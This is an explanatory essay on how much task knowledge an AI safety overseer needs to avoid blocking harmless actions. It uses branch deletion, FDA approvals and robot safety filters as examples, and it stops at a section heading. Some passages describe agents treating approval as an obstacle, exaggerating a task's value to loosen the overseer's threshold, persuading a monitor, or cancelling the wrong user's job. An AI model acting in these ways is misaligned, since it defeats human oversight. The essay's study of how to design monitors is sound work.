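# How much task competence a safety overseer needs to avoid overblocking

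## What a safety overseer does and the two ways it errs

A safety overseer is a person, program or model that can block, change or flag what an agent does for safety reasons. The agent is whoever or whatever does the task, such as a learner driver, a robot arm or a program that writes code. Overseers include a driving instructor with a second brake pedal, a moderator who removes posts from a website, a colleague who reviews a programmer's changes, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden) that holds back a chatbot's answer. They often know less about the work they judge than the agent doing it.

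Programmers keep a project's code in a shared repository and work on separate versions of it, called branches, so that one person's unfinished change doesn't break everyone else's code. Old branches pile up, so a user might ask a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent might then list the branches on the shared server, pick some out by a pattern in their names and issue a command to delete them. Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a similar internal incident in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

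Suppose two branches on the agent's list haven't changed in four months. One is for a feature the team abandoned, and the other contains a finished fix that is waiting for a customer's approval. The delete command looks the same for both, and outward signs do little to distinguish them. The code-hosting site GitHub lists both as "stale" because neither has changed in the past three months, and GitHub's *Viewing branches in your repository* recommends using that list to choose which branches to delete.

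Deleting the first branch does no harm, but deleting the second disrupts the repair and closes any open pull request (a request to merge the branch's changes into the main code). On GitHub's website, a user must confirm that the pull request may close before deleting such a branch (GitHub, *Delete a branch with an open pull request*, 2022). That prompt helps a person who knows what the pull request was for, but it never appears for a branch without a pull request, even if a nightly script still reads that branch.

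An overseer who knows nothing about the project can block both deletions or allow both, and either way it gets one wrong. Anthropic's own overseer, auto mode, uses a model to check the agent's riskier commands before they run, and it leans towards blocking. Its default block rules, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, include "deleting remote branches", and the rule doesn't mention whether anyone still uses the branch. Anthropic's reasons for blocking the cleanup are sensible: the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may only have meant the copies on their own machine. But if nobody was using the branch and the user did want it deleted, the overseer has stopped harmless work.

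Overseers of this kind are now common. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviewer is separate from the agent because training pushes the agent to finish the user's task, so the agent may treat a request for approval as another obstacle. The reviewer has the narrower job of deciding whether a proposed action should run.

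### Counting the errors

An overseer can err by stopping a harmless action, which is a wrong block (false positive), or by letting a harmful one through, which is a miss (false negative). Whether a decision is an error depends on whether the action was actually harmful, regardless of how good the overseer's reasons were. An overseer that stops the deletion of a dead branch has made a wrong block, even if nobody in its position could have known the deletion was harmless. Overblocking means stopping harmless actions often enough to do real damage to the work.

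The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the overseer blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Recall is the share of harmful actions that it blocks, so a recall of 90% means a false-negative rate of 10%. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were harmful.

People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate because both get worse when an overseer blocks harmless actions. Under the formulas in Google's introductory machine learning material, the false-positive rate is wrong blocks divided by all harmless actions, while precision is correct blocks divided by all blocks. An overseer can therefore have a very low false-positive rate and still have very poor precision.

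What drives the two apart is the base rate, meaning the share of all actions that are harmful before anyone checks them.

Most overseers can't see directly whether an action is harmful, so they estimate something like a probability of harm (a classifier computes a number, a person has a hunch). They block the action when the estimate is above some level, called the threshold. Raising the threshold usually means fewer wrong blocks but more misses. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is.

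No threshold makes the overseer treat the two deletions differently in the branch case, though. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance of harm for both. A threshold of 20% blocks both, and a threshold of 40% allows both. To tell them apart, the overseer needs another fact, such as that a customer is waiting for the repair on one of the branches. The basic reason to care about an overseer's knowledge is that knowing more can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

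### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. An overseer with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions, but it also stops about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Allowed | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
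| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

So 9 of this overseer's roughly 109 blocks are correct, a precision of about 8%, and the other 100 or so stop harmless work.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The first term in the denominator counts right blocks and the second counts wrong ones. In the example, r is 0.9 but multiplies a base rate of only 0.001, while the false-positive rate of 0.01 multiplies 0.999, nearly everything the agent does. Wrong blocks therefore outnumber right ones by about eleven to one.

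If the overseer had perfect recall and caught all 10 harmful actions, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. If recall stayed at 90% but the false-positive rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, precision would rise to about 47%. When harm is rare, nearly all of the gain in precision comes from recognising harmless actions as harmless.

The base rate matters just as much. Take the original overseer and try it on a test set in which half the actions are harmful, and its precision is about 99%. Nothing about the overseer has changed. Anyone who reads a precision figure from a balanced test and expects the same in daily use is in for a shock, and the false-positive rate is the safer number to carry over, provided the harmless cases in the test resemble the harmless cases in real work. (Often they don't.)

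Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less helpful. The overseer in the table is 99% accurate, but one that never blocks anything would be 99.9% accurate, since only 10 of the 10,000 actions are harmful. Google similarly warns that when only 1% of cases are positive, a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but useless.

The figure of 10 in 10,000 is invented, but a low base rate is realistic for coding and office agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of the sampled agent actions looked irreversible, and many irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are harmless.

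In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through the same problem for software that watches a computer system's logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records, for a total of 20 suspicious records. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of them, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. If instead the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%.

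Axelsson worried that people who answer alarms would start to ignore real ones after too many false ones. He had no experiments on break-in alarms, but research on the operators of power stations, mills and ships suggested to him that most people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. Wrong blocks can therefore cause misses, at least where a person has to act on each warning. An overseer that blocks automatically doesn't have this problem in the same form, although its users may get fed up and switch it off.

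Low precision does not by itself prove overblocking. The overseer in the example interferes with 1% of the agent's harmless actions, and the damage depends on how much each block disrupts the work. The 100 wrong blocks are a nuisance if the agent can find another route in a few seconds, but they may cause the project to fail if each one halts the job until a person returns. One of the 10 harmful actions could also be bad enough that stopping it would justify all 100 wrong blocks.

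Even a low rate of wrong blocks can disrupt most long tasks. Suppose an agent needs 200 harmless steps to finish a job, and each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked. The chance of no wrong blocks is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so about 87% of such jobs hit at least one. In practice, wrong blocks tend to cluster, because an overseer that misreads a command will probably misread it again. Some jobs therefore have no wrong blocks, while others become close to impossible.

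### Four kinds of task competence

"Understanding the task" covers at least four different things, and an overseer can have any of them without the rest. Saying that an overseer that blocks too much needs to understand the task better therefore doesn't specify what it lacks.

1. Knowing what counts as harm. An overseer needs this to see that putting a company's script on a public code-sharing page may be a leak, even when the agent only wants help with debugging.
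2. Knowing the situation, meaning the facts of this particular case. Whether a customer is waiting for the repair on a branch is a fact of this kind, and so is what the user actually asked for.
3. Knowing what the task is worth: what people gain if a harmless action goes ahead and lose if the overseer blocks it. A tidier list of branches can wait until Monday, and a fix for a shop whose checkout has stopped working can't.
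4. Being able to do the task. An overseer who can write such commands will notice that the pattern "release-1*", which the agent meant for one old branch, also matches release-10 and release-11.

The situation is the easiest of the four to underrate, because the same action can be fine or terrible depending on facts that don't appear in the command. Anthropic gives the example of a push, the command that sends code to a repository. Sending a team's code to its own private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak. General knowledge about leaks can't settle which is happening, so somebody has to look up where the code is going. Anthropic's overseer now does this, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, it also gets a report on what unsaved work there is.

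Ownership is another fact of this sort. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, but that job might have belonged to a colleague. An expert in computing clusters who had never met these people could not tell whose job it was any better than a beginner could.

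Ignorance of the situation can cause either error. A cautious overseer blocks the deletion of a dead branch because it can't rule out that someone needs it, while another sees nothing alarming and allows a deletion it would have stopped if it had known more. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* reports Anthropic's warning that auto mode's overseer may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the user's systems.

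The four kinds are also found in different people. The user who made a request generally knows best what it meant and how much it matters, but may not know what a long command does. Trębacz and colleagues list lack of expertise and fatigue among the reasons people approve commands they don't fully understand. A security specialist may recognise a leak at once but not know whether the deadline is today. A programmer from another company could do the whole job without knowing which branch the customer is waiting for.

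The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The Commission's *Article 14* page adds that the system must enable those people, as far as is appropriate, to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Most of these requirements concern knowledge of the system, and neither article specifies how well the overseer must know the task the system performs. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, Process Excellence Network's *EU AI Act 2026* reports, which leaves some time to work this out.

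Giving an overseer more knowledge can make it less independent if that knowledge comes from the agent. Independence is how far the overseer's errors, goals and information are separate from the agent's. The agent is usually the easiest source, since it has just been looking at the branches and can report that nobody uses them. But if the agent is mistaken about a branch and the overseer takes its word, the overseer will be mistaken too. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from its overseer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the overseer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

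Which of the four kinds of competence does an overseer need, how much of each, and how much independence does it give up to get them?

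## How the worth of a task should change the decision to block

To decide whether to block an action that it estimates has a 2% chance of causing harm, an overseer also needs to know how bad the harm would be and what people would lose if the action didn't happen.

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost if it is, and V the value of the action if it turns out to be harmless. On average, allowing the action is worth

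(1 − p)V − pH

Blocking is worth 0, if nothing else happens after a block. Allowing is therefore better as long as (1 − p)V is greater than pH, which rearranges to V > p(V + H). So the overseer should block when

p > V / (V + H)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It rises with the value of the task and falls with the cost of the harm.

Suppose the harm would cost 1,000, in hours or dollars or any other unit, and p is 0.02 for two different tasks.

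| | Urgent repair | Tidying up |
|---|---|---|
| Value if harmless (V) | 100 | 1 |
| Threshold, V / (V + H) | about 0.091 | about 0.001 |
| Average worth of allowing | 98 − 20 = 78 | 0.98 − 20 = about −19 |
| Best decision | Allow | Block |

An overseer with one fixed threshold can't get both of these right. If the threshold is below 2%, it blocks both and loses the 78. If the threshold is above 2%, it allows both, and the pair is worth only about 59. An overseer that sets V to zero has a threshold of zero, so it blocks every action that carries any risk, including nearly every useful one.

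Under the rule, an overseer can be doing its job even if most of the tasks it blocks would have been harmless. If it blocks 1,000 tidying jobs, each with a 2% chance of harm, about 980 of them would have been harmless. Allowing all 1,000 would still have led to a net loss of about 19,000.

V is the value lost by blocking the task, which may be much less than the task's whole value. If the tidying can wait until Monday, V is only the value lost through the delay. Similarly, if a backup exists, H is only the time and effort needed to restore from it.

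The rule is standard in machine learning for turning a classifier's estimate into a decision. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. If these costs differ from case to case, each case gets its own threshold. OpenAI uses a similar calculation to decide when a code-review comment is worth making.

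Charles Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers a bank that approves or refuses card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns it 2%. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudster gains $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if the chance is above about 2%. The bank should therefore refuse some large payments that are almost certainly honest.

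Elkan also warns that people who count missed opportunities as losses often measure them from different starting points. An overseer's designer could easily count V twice, by adding it for an allowed action and subtracting it for a wrong block, which would raise the threshold for the urgent repair from 9% to 17%.

*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the rule requires p to be a calibrated probability, so that about 2% of the actions rated at 2% are harmful. A score that only ranks actions from least to most suspicious isn't enough. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) tested a classifier that looked for vandals' edits and found that the threshold that worked best on held-out data was consistently higher than the formula's. Once a false accusation counted as more than 30 times as bad as a missed vandal, the best threshold was 1, and the classifier was no use for telling edits apart.

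### Moving the threshold or telling cases apart better

Knowing V lets the overseer work out where to set its threshold, but doesn't improve its discrimination, which is its ability to tell which actions are harmful.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an overseer's recall, on the vertical axis, against its false-positive rate, on the horizontal axis, at every possible threshold. The curve runs from the bottom-left corner, where the overseer blocks nothing and so catches no harm, to the top-right corner, where it blocks everything. If the overseer guesses at random, the curve is a straight diagonal, because it blocks harmful and harmless actions at the same rate. A better overseer's curve bends towards the top left, where recall is high and wrong blocks are few.

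Here are some points on the curves of two imaginary overseers. For each, the suspicion scores of harmless and harmful actions form two bell curves of equal width, a standard model in signal detection theory (the study of how observers tell signal from noise). The centres of the bell curves are one standard deviation apart for the weak overseer and two for the strong one.

| False-positive rate | Recall, weak overseer | Recall, strong overseer |
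|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 2% | 16% | 50% |

Changing the threshold moves an overseer up or down its column. The weak overseer can cut its wrong blocks from 16% to 2%, but its recall then falls from 50% to 16%. An overseer with better discrimination, shown in a different column, can reduce both errors at once. With a threshold between the last two rows, the strong overseer wrongly blocks 7% of harmless actions and catches 69% of harmful ones, which is better on both measures than the weak overseer's middle row.

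The best point on a curve depends on V, H and the base rate b. One more percentage point of wrong blocks is worth accepting only if it raises recall by more than (1 − b)V / (bH) points. With a base rate of 0.1% and H at 1,000, that is about 1 point of recall when V is 1, and about 100 points when V is 100. Only the very start of a curve is that steep, so on valuable work the overseer should block only the few actions it finds most suspicious.

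Medical scans offer real examples because a later test often shows who was right. In *Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature*, three radiologists judged 604 lymph nodes from patients with rectal cancer.

| Radiologist | Cancerous nodes caught | Healthy nodes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 37% | 16% |
| Mid-career | 55% | 29% |
| Senior | 39% | 5% |

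The senior radiologist made fewer errors of both kinds than the junior one, though almost all of the improvement was in false alarms. The mid-career radiologist mostly flagged more nodes, catching 49 more cancerous ones than the senior radiologist and raising 70 more false alarms. That is the better record if a missed cancer is worse than about one and a half false alarms, which it probably is. The senior radiologist may therefore have been the most discerning of the three but not the most useful. The table has only one reader at each level, so it can't show how seniority affects performance in general.

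A study of tuberculosis scans, *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing*, is a reason not to use years of experience as a measure of how well a reader distinguishes patients with the disease from those without it. The radiologist with 22 years' experience missed 16% of the cases and had a false-alarm rate of 37%, while the one with 8 years missed 27% and had a false-alarm rate of 18%. The radiologist with 15 years did worse than the 8-year reader on both measures. Combining all three readers cut the misses to 9% but raised false alarms to 47%. The miss rates are rough because there were only 55 tuberculosis cases, but adding reviewers who can each raise an alarm looks much like lowering the threshold for an alarm.

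Practice can improve discrimination, at least for beginners. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) had radiologists and novices look for three kinds of lesion in four sessions of 500 trials. The novices improved after the first session, largely because they raised fewer false alarms.

Of the four kinds of competence, knowing what a task is worth sets the threshold, while knowing what counts as harm, knowing the situation and being able to do the task can all improve the curve. If an overseer blocks the deletion of a dead branch because it can't see whether anyone uses the branch, telling it how valuable tidy repositories are won't fix the problem.

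### Who gets the blame

V is what people lose from a wrong block, but the overseer, or whoever runs it, may lose nothing. If a manager assigns a reviewer blame A for each wrong block and M for each miss, the reviewer's own best threshold is A / (A + M). When nobody complains about wrong blocks, A is zero, and the reviewer does best by blocking anything with any risk at all. Teaching this reviewer about the task won't change that, since they may already know that the repair is worth 100.

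Drug regulators are the best-known case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a bad drug (a miss) or reject or delay a good one (a wrong block). *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* argues that the victims of a bad drug are identifiable and may appear on television, while nobody can name the people who died waiting for a good one. The Hoover Institution makes a similar argument about officials' self-interest. Both sources advocate faster approval. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, as saying that he could find no congressional investigation of a failure to approve a drug, while the hearings that criticised approvals were too many to count.

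The FDA does get some blame for delay, though. According to Olson (2002), its drug reviews took about two and a half years on average between 1980 and 1992, and complaints from AIDS activists, other patients and drug companies led to a law that gave the agency more money in return for faster reviews. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA reviews drugs faster when the disease has a rich patient organisation or gets more media coverage. So the pressure for speed depends on who can draw attention to a delay as well as on what the drug is worth. Understaffing also caused some of the delay. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) found that, across 843 applications, reviews got 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff.

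In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) tried to work out, disease by disease, whether the FDA is too cautious. By convention, a drug trial's pass mark gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. They assumed that each new drug has an even chance of working and that a useless one has side effects. They took the harm of each disease and of medical side effects from a national study of death and disability. On a scale from 0 to 1, pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05 and side effects 0.07. They used these scores to calculate the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm for each of 25 leading causes of death.

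For pancreatic cancer, the best pass mark lets a useless drug through 27.9% of the time, about eleven times the conventional rate. For prostate cancer the figure is 1.2%, so the convention is too lax. These percentages are false-approval rates, not thresholds on p, but the same estimates of harm can be used in the rule above. A regulator who accepted those estimates would reject a pancreatic cancer drug only if it was more than about 91% likely to be useless (0.71 / 0.78). For prostate cancer the threshold would be around 40%.

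The calculation also shows when it is worth waiting for a larger trial, which better separates effective drugs from useless ones. The best trial of a prostate cancer drug has 2,414 patients in each group and passes 98% of effective drugs. A conventional trial, with 1,345 in each group, finishes sooner but passes only 90% of effective drugs and more of the useless ones. For pancreatic cancer, where waiting does so much harm, the best trial has only 1,027 patients in each group.

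A critic writing for FEE objects that the study takes the supply of new drugs as given. Expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs, the critic argues, so caution would do even more harm than the study estimates. I think the opposite worry is more serious. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) raises it by examining whether a company could profit by testing a placebo.

It puts the cost of the final round of trials at $50 million. With a 27.9% chance of approval, a useless drug is worth testing if approval would bring in more than about $180 million, compared with $2 billion at a 2.5% chance. A looser pass mark could therefore attract more useless drugs, and the even odds that Montazerhodjat and Lo assume would no longer hold. This weakens their figure of 27.9% more than their general point that the pass mark should depend on the disease.

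The 1992 law also shows a risk of penalising delay. It tied the FDA's funding to review deadlines, and Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals then clustered just before those deadlines. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later severe safety warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons.

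*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputes the safety result. After correcting for data errors and missing variables, they found no robust or significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side is neutral. Carpenter had already had to correct a separate article on the same deadlines, published in 2008. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted to omitting four or five warnings. His revised figures showed safety problems in 15% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the others. The safety link remains doubtful, but the bunching is a separate result, and it is a warning to anyone who wants to fix an overcautious overseer by punishing slowness. The FDA's deadlines took some account of V by allowing six months for priority drugs and ten or twelve for most others,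 but two classes are too few to reflect what each drug is worth.

### When a fixed limit makes sense

Some overseers ignore V on purpose. Auto mode's default rule against deleting remote branches contains nothing about how useful the deletion would be. In Neyman-Pearson classification, a more flexible version, the designer caps one error rate, say misses at 1%, and then makes the other as low as possible. The drug trial's 2.5% is a cap of this kind. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that such conventions came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

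One argument for fixed limits is that some harms are enormous. If the harm H is 1,000,000, the risk threshold for blocking is about 1 in 1,000 for a task worth 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 for a task worth 1. Few overseers can estimate risks that small. If the overseer can't reliably establish that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, it should block both tasks, and knowing the task's worth V doesn't change the decision.

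The argument is stronger when a single disaster could bankrupt the company. Suppose an action is worth 100 and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000. The rule allows it because the average gain is about 50. But over 20,000 such actions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. A large company might survive the loss and still come out ahead, but a company bankrupted by the first disaster would lose all the gains from later actions. For the rule to work, H would have to include those lost gains.

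Taken to the extreme, though, this argument would have the overseer go back to blocking everything, because an infinite H gives a threshold of zero. A fixed limit works best on a narrow class of actions that the overseer can recognise, such as wiping a production database. Irreversibility isn't enough to define that class, because blocking an action can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a drug arrives.

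Quite rough estimates of V can be enough, which weakens another argument, that nobody can estimate V reliably. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) treat estimation as an ordinary part of the problem, since costs and probabilities are both unknown for new cases and a program has to learn to estimate them. In the example at the start, the urgent repair is worth 100, and the overseer makes the right decision as long as it puts the value above about 20. It would have to overestimate the value of the tidying job twentyfold to make the wrong decision there. Sorting tasks into trivial, ordinary and urgent may be enough when their values differ this much, and a fixed threshold works almost as well as a varying one when the values are close together.

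The hardest objection to answer is that agents and users can exaggerate a task's worth. If an agent can convince the overseer that the tidying job is worth 10,000, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 91%, and the overseer allows almost anything. Research on drug approval treats such behaviour as normal. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), companies know more about their drugs than the regulator does and decide whether to apply after seeing its threshold. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) builds on work in which applicants must pay to enter, which can make a bad application unprofitable.

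A coding agent may exaggerate the task's value, V, so the overseer can get V from someone else, such as the person who assigned the work. That person may exaggerate too, especially if the harm would fall on somebody else. A user who risks only their own files has much less reason to do so. The overseer can also cap V. If the cap is 100 and the harm, H, is 1,000, no claim of urgency can raise the threshold above about 9%, but the overseer can still assign a higher V to a repair than to a tidy-up.

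## What an overseer must be able to tell apart

Some harmful actions look the same to an overseer as harmless ones, as with the two stale branches. The overseer then has to block both or allow both, wherever it sets its threshold.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a simple way to count how often an overseer is stuck like this. The paper is about robots, but the method works just as well for branches.

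### Counting the cases that look alike

In an invented example, an overseer reviews 120 requests to delete a branch, of which 100 are harmless and 20 are harmful. It sees only which of three time bands each branch last changed in. It treats all requests in a band alike, so each band is what Mootz and colleagues call a cell.

| Cell | Last change | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Over a year ago | 60 | 0 |
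| B | Three months to a year ago | 30 | 5 |
| C | Under three months ago | 10 | 15 |

The overlap is the share of harmless cases that are in a cell with at least one harmful case. Cells B and C contain both harmful and harmless requests. Together they hold 40 of the 100 harmless requests, so the overlap is 40%.

Mootz and colleagues prove that an overseer that makes one decision per cell and never misses must block at least the overlap. To avoid every miss, it has to block every cell that contains a harmful case. Blocking a cell also blocks the harmless cases in it. Those are exactly the cases that the overlap counts, so the overseer can't block fewer. It needn't block more either, because it can allow all the other cells without missing anything. If cell j contains a_j harmless cases and b_j harmful ones, then

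overlap = (sum of a_j over cells where b_j > 0) / (sum of a_j over all cells)

Now suppose the overseer can also look up whether any person or program has read a branch in the past month. This splits cell B in two. One new cell has 25 branches with no recent readers, all harmless to delete. The other has 10 branches with recent readers, 5 harmless to delete and 5 harmful. The overlap falls to 15%, and the overseer avoids 25 wrong blocks without any added misses.

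The overseer could instead keep its old cells, allow all of B and block only C. Its wrong blocks would fall from 40 to 10, but it would miss five harmful deletions, a quarter of the total. Under the rule in the previous section, this is worth doing only if the harm from a harmful deletion is less than six times the benefit of a harmless one, since B has 30 harmless cases and 5 harmful ones.

For this more lenient overseer, the new fact does a different job. There are no wrong blocks in B left to remove, but the overseer can now block the ten branches with recent readers, which prevents five misses and adds five wrong blocks. (That is a good trade if a harmful deletion costs more than a harmless one gains.)

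Some facts don't reduce the overlap. For example, the overseer might learn which office each branch came from, and this might split B into one cell with 15 harmless and 3 harmful cases and another with 15 harmless and 2 harmful. Both cells would still be mixed, so the overlap would stay at 40%.

The overlap is also sensitive to single cases and to the size of the cells. One harmful case in cell A would raise it from 40% to 100%. Finer cells tend to lower it, and if every case had its own cell, the overlap would be zero and meaningless. It is useful for comparing overseers on the same data with equally fine cells, but much less useful for grading one overseer on its own.

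### Wrong blocks at a fixed miss rate

Most real overseers give each action a suspicion score and tolerate a few misses. A fair way to compare two of them is to set both to the same miss rate and count each one's wrong blocks.

Conformal calibration can set the overseer's miss rate. The designer takes known harmful actions that were not used to train the overseer, sorts them by suspicion score, and sets the threshold near the lowest score. If a new harmful action comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to land at any place in the ranking. With 598 old actions there are 599 places, so if the threshold is the 11th lowest score, the chance that the new action falls below it and is missed is at most 11 in 599, or about 1.8%.

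A warning system can meet a guarantee on misses however bad its scores are. As *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) points out, a system that always issues a warning catches everything. Bad scores lead to more wrong blocks. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, built a warning system for a small drone that compared the drone's current state with states from past flights. Using both safe and unsafe flights for comparison gave fewer false alarms than using unsafe flights alone, under the same guarantee on misses.

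The method needs examples of harm. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 2% takes at least 49 examples, and guaranteeing 0.1% takes 999. It therefore can't be used for disasters that have hardly ever happened.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, compared two overseers of a robot arm that tilted an opaque bottle, which was either empty or full of rice. One overseer had only a camera, and the other also had a touch sensor on the robot's finger. After conformal calibration, both let the robot spill the rice in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the overseer with the touch sensor allowed 60% of the pours and the camera-only one allowed 18%.

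The camera couldn't show what was in a bottle until the rice came out, so the camera-only overseer treated full and empty bottles almost alike, allowing 14% of pours from full bottles and 18% from empty ones. It could prevent most spills only by blocking most pours.

Overseers of software agents face the same limit when they see only the command. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out that a command doesn't show what the user authorised or whether the instruction came from the user. In a small test in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), a language model that judged actions against a cautious company policy, without seeing the situation, wrongly flagged 6 of 24 correct actions. The same model flagged none of them when it also saw the full situation.

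### A block that the camera sees and the overseer doesn't

An overseer can also lose a fact that its sensors picked up. Many robots plan with a learned simulator called a world model. Its encoder compresses camera images and sensor readings into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor forecasts how those numbers will change when the robot acts. An overseer built on top of the world model receives only the numbers.

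If the encoder gives a safe scene and a dangerous one the same representation, no later component can tell them apart. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example with two quantities, of which the encoder keeps only the first. The second quantity stays at zero in one run, which is safe, but in another it starts slightly above zero and grows exponentially until the system is in danger. The representation is identical throughout both runs. The world model's forecasts are also perfect, so checking them does not reveal the danger.

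Encoders can discard important facts because the usual training doesn't require keeping them. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove that an encoder can do as well as possible at its training task, predicting its own next representation, while discarding everything a controller needs to stabilize an unstable system. Their remedy is to also train the model to infer which actions led from one representation to a later one. This preserves whatever a robot's actions can affect, but it may not preserve information about a fixed obstacle, which those actions can't move.

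For their experiment on overlap, Mootz and colleagues put such an obstacle into a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped course towards a goal, with a single block placed at random. The block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The overseer checks each action, a series of five pushes, and brakes the ball if it refuses the action. An action counts as harmful if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows. In 3,000 episodes of random pushing, about 17% of the actions were harmful.

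The researchers built three overseers for the same planner. The first read the planner's representation, which came from a world model trained without safety labels. The second read the representation of a world model that was also trained to predict the safety labels, so that the planner's model and the overseer could share one representation. The third had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels and braking times. The researchers trained the same kind of small classifier on each representation and used conformal calibration to allow each a miss rate of 2%.

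| | Planner's representation | Jointly trained representation | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Harmful actions due to the block missed | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The separate encoder roughly halved the wrong blocks, and the planner reached 72% of goals with it, the same as with no overseer. Without an overseer, 37% of episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block, compared with 6% and 1% with the separate encoder. The other two overseers had even fewer wall contacts (1% or less), but mostly because they kept the ball from getting anywhere. They left the planner stuck in 61% and 68% of the episodes with a reachable goal, compared with 22% for the separate encoder.

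The overlap figures look much worse than the refusals because the theorem covers overseers that make one decision per cell and miss no harmful actions. The trained classifiers could separate actions within a cell, and they could miss 2% of the harmful ones. The cells were also large, with 96,000 actions divided among 900 cells, or over 100 per cell on average. If harm were spread evenly, about 18 actions in an average cell would be harmful. An encoder has to sort the actions quite well to leave any cell free of harmful ones.

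A more direct test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was harmful in one scene and safe in the other. The overseer that used the planner's representation gave the same answer to both scenes in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. The jointly trained overseer got both scenes right in 10% of pairs, and the one with the separate encoder in 86%.

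These results come from one maze and one world model, and the researchers trained the planner's representation and the joint one only once each. The 2% guarantee covers random pushes like those in the calibration data, but a planner's pushes aren't random. The figure for goals reached with the separate encoder also comes from a slightly different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions instead of 16%. These limitations seem unlikely to overturn a gap as large as 0% against 86% on the paired scenes, but the advantage could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

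### Misses that the average hides

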